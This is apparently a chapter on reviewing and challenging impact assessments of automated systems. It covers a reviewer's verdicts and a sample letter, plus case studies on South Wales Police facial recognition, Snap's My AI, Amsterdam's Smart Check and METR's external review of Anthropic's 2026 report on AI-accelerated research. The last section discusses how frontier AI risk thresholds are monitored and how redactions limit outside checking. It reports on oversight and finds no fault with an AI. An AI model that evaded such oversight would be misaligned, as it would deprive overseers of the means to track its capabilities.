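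The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities, and uses a chart of responsibilities to decide what to ask each of them. After the interviews, the assessor collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then rates 41 topics, such as alternatives, monitoring and plans for responding to harm, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one rating for the process and another for the results. In the final report, the assessor gives the system one of four grades and recommends improvements.

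The lowest grade is for inadequate access, so an organisation cannot earn a better one by withholding documents. The weakest part of the system decides the overall grade, so good statistical work cannot make up for a lack of monitoring, as it could if the grade were a sum of points. But a single "lagging" topic gives the whole system the second-lowest grade. Readers also need the individual ratings, because a system with one serious gap gets the same grade as a system with twenty.

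Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had wanted to be seen doing something with AI and had little evidence that the project was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people later but had no way to find out.

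Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the process after a short presentation. They generally found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but some expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

The trial shows that the interviews can uncover real problems, but it tested only part of the process. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They were also testing their own framework, which they had designed with the help of the first system. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the research centre that funded the work. A stronger test would have independent assessors grade the same systems separately and then track what the organisations changed.

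Outside firms also have no agreed standard to apply, as Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab found in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (2024). A firm's grade therefore partly reflects its own idea of good practice, and the city should ask to see the firm's criteria before hiring it.

### Reaching a verdict

The reviewer judges the assessment, not the system. A good assessment can show that a system is too harmful to launch, and a system that would have worked well can still have a bad assessment. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which checks the evidence behind proposed regulations, makes the same distinction.

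| Verdict | When to use it | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every claim that affects the decision has adequate evidence. | The version and use that the verdict covers |
| Accept with conditions | The remaining gaps are small, and somebody can check that the organisation has closed them. | Each condition, its owner, its deadline and what happens if they miss it |
| Return | The main claim may be true, but the evidence does not yet support it. | The test or document that would settle each point |
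| Reject | A known fact defeats the main claim, and more evidence would not help. | The fact, and what would have to change in the system |

Conditional approval is risky when the system is already running, because stopping a running system is harder than delaying a launch. The reviewer should give it only if the organisation has agreed to switch the system off if a condition isn't met by its deadline.

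The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) similarly let it advise approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it, or ask for more information. In September 2023, it considered seven projects. It advised that one proceed and another proceed with minor amendments, and asked for more information on the other five. The police don't have to follow its advice, but they ordinarily give reasons when they don't.

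Sending work back can lead to changes. According to the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, its concerns about a chatbot for non-emergency calls led the force to tell callers that they weren't talking to a person and to let them bypass the bot. This is the panel's own account, but the changes are specific enough for outsiders to check. The panel also asked to see the stalking tool again after further development.

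Reviewers outside AI also often send assessments back. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that 70% of UK assessments were good enough when departments first submitted them, and 28% received a notice of concerns. By the end of the process, 95% had passed. Departments can evidently fix their documents, but these figures don't show whether the regulations also improved.

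A return should be specific and say what has to wait. In the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*, the board gave a negative opinion with numbered findings, and told officials to revise the report before they consulted other Commission departments. The city's reviewer could write a shorter letter along the same lines:

Our verdict to the housing committee and the head of the rent-support scheme is to return the impact assessment of the rent-support model, and we ask them not to launch the model on the present evidence. The assessment's main claim is that the two readers will wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of the eligible tenants whom the model flags, and that about 53 households a year will lose their support for good. The claim that the city now pays applicants during the check holds, since test applications stayed in payment after the model flagged them.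 The main claim does not yet hold. The 20% rate before safeguards comes from 25 files, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 41%, or about 73 to 433 households a year. Nobody has tested whether second readers catch half of the mistakes, and the post is vacant. The city's own estimate is exactly 5%, which does not meet its limit of fewer than 5%. The monthly alarm might not go off even if about 170 households a year lose their support. Before the assessment is resubmitted, we ask the city to fill the second reader's post and show the date of the payroll record on both readers' screens. We also ask it to plant 400 files from eligible tenants in the ordinary queue, count more than 12 wrong refusals as a fail, report the results separately for second-language applicants, and set an alarm threshold for planted files after launch. It is for the committee to decide whether 53 households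 a year would be tolerable if the tests confirm that figure, and we ask it to publish its reasons with the decision.

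## Four assessments that were challenged and what followed

The rent scheme's reviewer has some advantages. The city asked for the review, the model has not launched, and a committee is waiting for the verdict. Real challengers tend to arrive later and see less. Ed Bridges had to sue a police force. The UK's data protection regulator needed a formal notice to get the risk assessments for a chatbot on Snapchat. Journalists published their findings on an Amsterdam welfare model two years after its pilot. The outside evaluators who studied Anthropic's research could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded them.

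### South Wales Police and facial recognition

South Wales Police used AFR Locate, which scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a watchlist. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), the force used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The police did not suspect the great majority of these people of anything. Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, came within range of the cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He challenged the force in court with support from the pressure group Liberty.

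The force's data protection impact assessment discussed the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but on the basis that AFR Locate did not infringe that right.

The lawsuit gave Bridges good access to documents. In the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), his lawyers recommended that the judges read the data protection assessment, the force's equality assessment, the witness statements and the reports of an expert, Anil Jain. But the software's manufacturer considered the details of its training data commercially confidential and would not reveal them, so neither Bridges nor the police could examine the data for bias.

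Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds (GDPR.Report, *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules*, 2020). The first was that there was no clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. This gave officers more discretion than Article 8 allows (Capsticks, *Key court judgment for police services considering automated facial recognition technology*).

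Because of that finding, the Court of Appeal also held that the assessment was deficient, since the force had written it as if Article 8 was not infringed. The force had not assessed the risks that came from the gaps in its rules, or described any measures to deal with them. Capsticks, a law firm, calls this a "technical knockout", which is fair in that the fault followed from the ruling on the first ground. It was still a serious fault, because the force had assumed there was no infringement instead of examining whether there was one. Better drafting would not have fixed this, because the force first needed rules on places and watchlists.

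The third successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. The court saw no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out. The judges understood why the manufacturer wanted to keep its data secret but did not accept this as an excuse for the police. If a public body cannot get the data it needs to check a product for bias, it has to check another way or not use the product.

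The challenge did not stop the police from using facial recognition. The court held that its use on Bridges was proportionate because the possible benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. Bridges had argued that the judges should also count everyone else the cameras scanned, but they refused to multiply a minor effect by the number of people. An impact assessor would normally treat half a million scans as a reason for a higher rating. A claim by one person is therefore a poor way to test a harm that is small for each person but spread across a whole city.

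The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales, published national guidance on live facial recognition. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published bias tests that the South Wales force and London's Metropolitan Police had commissioned. South Wales Police has since resumed using the technology.

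The wider legal question is still open. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists scanning people's faces in public without their consent among the human rights concerns that members of Parliament heard. The committee calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

### Snap's five versions

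My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. It runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, and Snap, the company behind the app, built it quickly. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI to paying subscribers on Monday 27 February. The first version of its data protection impact assessment was dated the previous Friday. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the dates of that version and the four that followed:

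| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | First version of the assessment |
| 27 February | Launch to subscribers |
| 13 April | Second version |
| 19 April | Launch to all UK users |
| 19 May | Third version; the regulator formally demands every version |
| 26 May | Fourth version |
| 6 October | The regulator provisionally finds that Snap broke the law |
| 22 November | Fifth version |

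Snap had asked for a meeting in March, but it took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the regulator informally asked to see the assessment in May, Snap replied that it was a "live document" and offered to answer eight general questions about generative AI instead. The regulator then issued a formal notice.

Even then, Snap sent the first three versions with parts blacked out. It said it had removed confidential links to internal resources and reviews, which it did not consider material. But Snap later told the regulator that the internal documents listed in its assessments contained its detailed privacy and risk analysis. A reader of the redacted versions would have had the summary but no way to find that analysis. The regulator insisted on full copies, and on 5 June it received them for the first four versions.

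They did not satisfy the regulator. Its provisional findings in October were that Snap had failed to:

- describe properly what it did with people's data;
- assess whether that use was necessary and proportionate, given how generative AI changed the data it handled;
- assess the risks of aiming marketing at 13- to 17-year-olds, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, and of users not understanding how the new technology used their data;
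- identify measures to deal with the risks.

Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry* describes the fourth version's risk assessment as a cursory table. The table rated likelihood, severity and overall risk without explaining any of the ratings.

The lack of detail about teenagers mattered because they used the chatbot heavily. From 1 March to 18 April, before the full launch, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 25.5% of daily active subscribers in March, and about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in figures that Snap supplied a year later. An assessment based on the whole app's age profile would have underestimated the share of children among My AI's users by more than half.

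The first four versions also appeared to conclude that My AI left 13- to 17-year-olds at high risk. Under UK data protection law, a company that still expects a high risk after taking measures must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. Snap said it had recorded the high risk by mistake and supported this with a signed witness statement. The regulator accepted the explanation, which settled the legal point in Snap's favour. But by Snap's own account, its assessment contained a wrong conclusion about the risk to children for almost nine months, until the fifth version replaced it. Snap opened the chatbot to every UK user during that time.

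In October, the regulator also threatened to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an acceptable assessment. Snap submitted the fifth version 47 days later. It described the data processing in far more detail, considered how generative AI differed from Snap's existing services, examined the risks to teenagers specifically, and explained how far each measure would reduce each risk. Snap might have improved the document anyway, but the four versions it wrote before the threat all had the same basic faults.

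In May 2024 the regulator concluded that the fifth version met the legal requirements and that there were no grounds for an enforcement notice. ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and reminded companies that it can fine them. But a company could also conclude from the case that it can launch first and fix its assessment later. Snap launched with a poor assessment, kept the chatbot running during the investigation, and avoided an enforcement notice by submitting a good assessment nine months after launch.

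The investigation also covered only Snap's duties to assess risk and to consult, as they stood on 22 November 2023, and the regulator made no findings about the rest of Snap's data processing. The law requires a company to assess the risks properly but does not set a safety score for the chatbot, so approval of the fifth version does not show how much safer My AI became for a 14-year-old. The public copy of the decision gives the percentages of teenage users but blacks out the numbers, so outsiders cannot calculate how many children were exposed.

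### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care before it began. Officials in its welfare department wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and followed emerging good practice on responsible AI. Their model, Smart Check, labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. A member of staff would check each label. The city committed to deciding after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

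The city tested this modest claim twice. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. In response, the developers *reweighted* the training data so that some past cases influenced the model more than others. They then tried the corrected model on real applications from April to July 2023.

In the pilot, the model was biased again, but this time it unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The city dropped Smart Check because of the remaining biases, according to a project summary on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site.

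Reweighting can have this effect because it fits a correction to old data. If the new applicants differ from the old ones, the correction may be too strong for some groups and too weak for others. The old data may also have been misleading. Staff learn most about the applicants they choose to investigate, so if they investigated some groups more readily, the records will contain more problems from those groups even if all groups make mistakes equally often.

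A short pilot can also mislead in either direction. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model wrongly flags 12% of eligible women and 8% of eligible men. A pilot would need about 880 eligible people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 200 of each, the chance would be about 25%. A city that plans to stop if a model treats groups unequally should therefore calculate how large the pilot must be before running it.

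The Participatieraad, Amsterdam's citizen council for work, participation and income, objected to the plan before the pilot. Its members include people on benefits. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input on the algorithm's design and use as valuable. The council had the earliest opportunity to object of any challenger in these cases, but it could only advise, and the pilot went ahead.

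Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the project. According to their article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund also published, the city answered a public records request with several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. This was far more than most outsiders get, and it let the journalists study how the model behaved instead of relying on the city's description. In 2025, when the system was no longer live, they reported that it had been neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

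The objections to Smart Check could not settle whether the existing procedure was better. After the city dropped the model, staff still had to decide whom to investigate. They may have biases that are harder to measure than a model's, because a caseworker cannot repeat last year's decisions under the same conditions. Amsterdam still deserves credit for publishing its plan, running a pilot that could fail, and acting on the result, whereas Robodebt's officials continued despite years of tribunal decisions against them.

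### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its most advanced models. One concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what their systems can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risks as its models improve, sets a threshold for this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI and not to other causes such as more computing power.

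Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes to the policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the main claims, which are that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, and that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

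METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, challenged the second claim on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of their case came from the difference between two versions of the same report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in detail in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures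 that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The evaluators thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was not false on that figure, since 1.97 is below 2, but no one can measure research speed to within 1.5%. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was confident it was below its limit, when its own staff considered it plausible that it was above. The omission mattered because the limit is supposed to give early warning.

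METR also made its own estimate, with unusually good access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment from Anthropic but was given free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

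The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if the score used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean it now rises by 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
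|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that assumption alone can move the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

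According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

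The October estimate cannot prove on its own that the August report was misleading. It describes a later date and compares Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while the August claim compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI. The private wording is stronger evidence because Anthropic wrote it at the same time as the public wording and about the same thing.

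METR (2026) had already raised objections in May, when it reviewed the same section of the February report. The report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. The survey of employees was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which was the main question by November.

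### What the redactions leave to check

The terms of METR's access changed during 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff worked from the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much better access for the November assessment, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

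METR used that right in the summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they could not have learned if the report had simply left the evidence out.

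Outsiders can compare the August claim with the policy's threshold and examine METR's reasoning about benchmarks, but they still cannot check the most important step. The benchmark results are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR chose "about twice" partly because of evidence that the public cannot see. An outsider who thinks 1.4 is the better estimate, which would put Anthropic below its threshold, cannot tell whether that evidence justifies the higher figure. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

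Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She compared the public version with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her comparison is easy to follow, but like any outside reader, she has to take the estimate on trust.

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed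 to that change, but the risk of lawsuits for misleading investors also gives companies a reason to be careful.

A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

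The commercial argument has some force, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. Companies may also disclose less if every disclosure brings only criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the August report because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But neither argument is a reason to stop a trustworthy outsider from seeing the evidence in private, since METR had already done so.

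### Access, timing and power

| Challenger | What the challenger could see | When | What the challenger could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | The force's assessments and witness statements, but not the software's training data | Judgment over two and a half years after the cameras first scanned him | Obtain a court ruling against the force |
| UK data protection regulator | All versions of Snap's assessment, after a formal notice | Provisional findings seven months after launch | Order Snap to stop using the data, or fine it |
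| Amsterdam's citizen council | The plans for the model | Before the pilot | Advise |
| Journalists in Amsterdam | Versions of the model and data from the pilot | Published two years after the pilot | Publish |
| METR | Internal data and staff, but no use of unreleased models | Published about 12 weeks after the risk report | Publish, subject to redactions |

The challengers rarely had both good access and real power. METR probably learned more about the organisation it examined than any other challenger did, but it could not require Anthropic to change its assessment. The regulator could have interrupted My AI, but it was investigating whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, which Snap could resolve by writing a better document. Amsterdam's council spoke up early enough to prevent harm but had no vote. Smart Check was the only system that was stopped for good, and the city that owned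 it made that decision based on its own results.

One way to bring access and power together is to show the evidence privately to a body that can act on it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, proposed this in a reply to White on the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Members of Parliament would need expert help to redo METR's analysis, but they can question ministers and change the law. Byrne asked for the unredacted report by 11 December.
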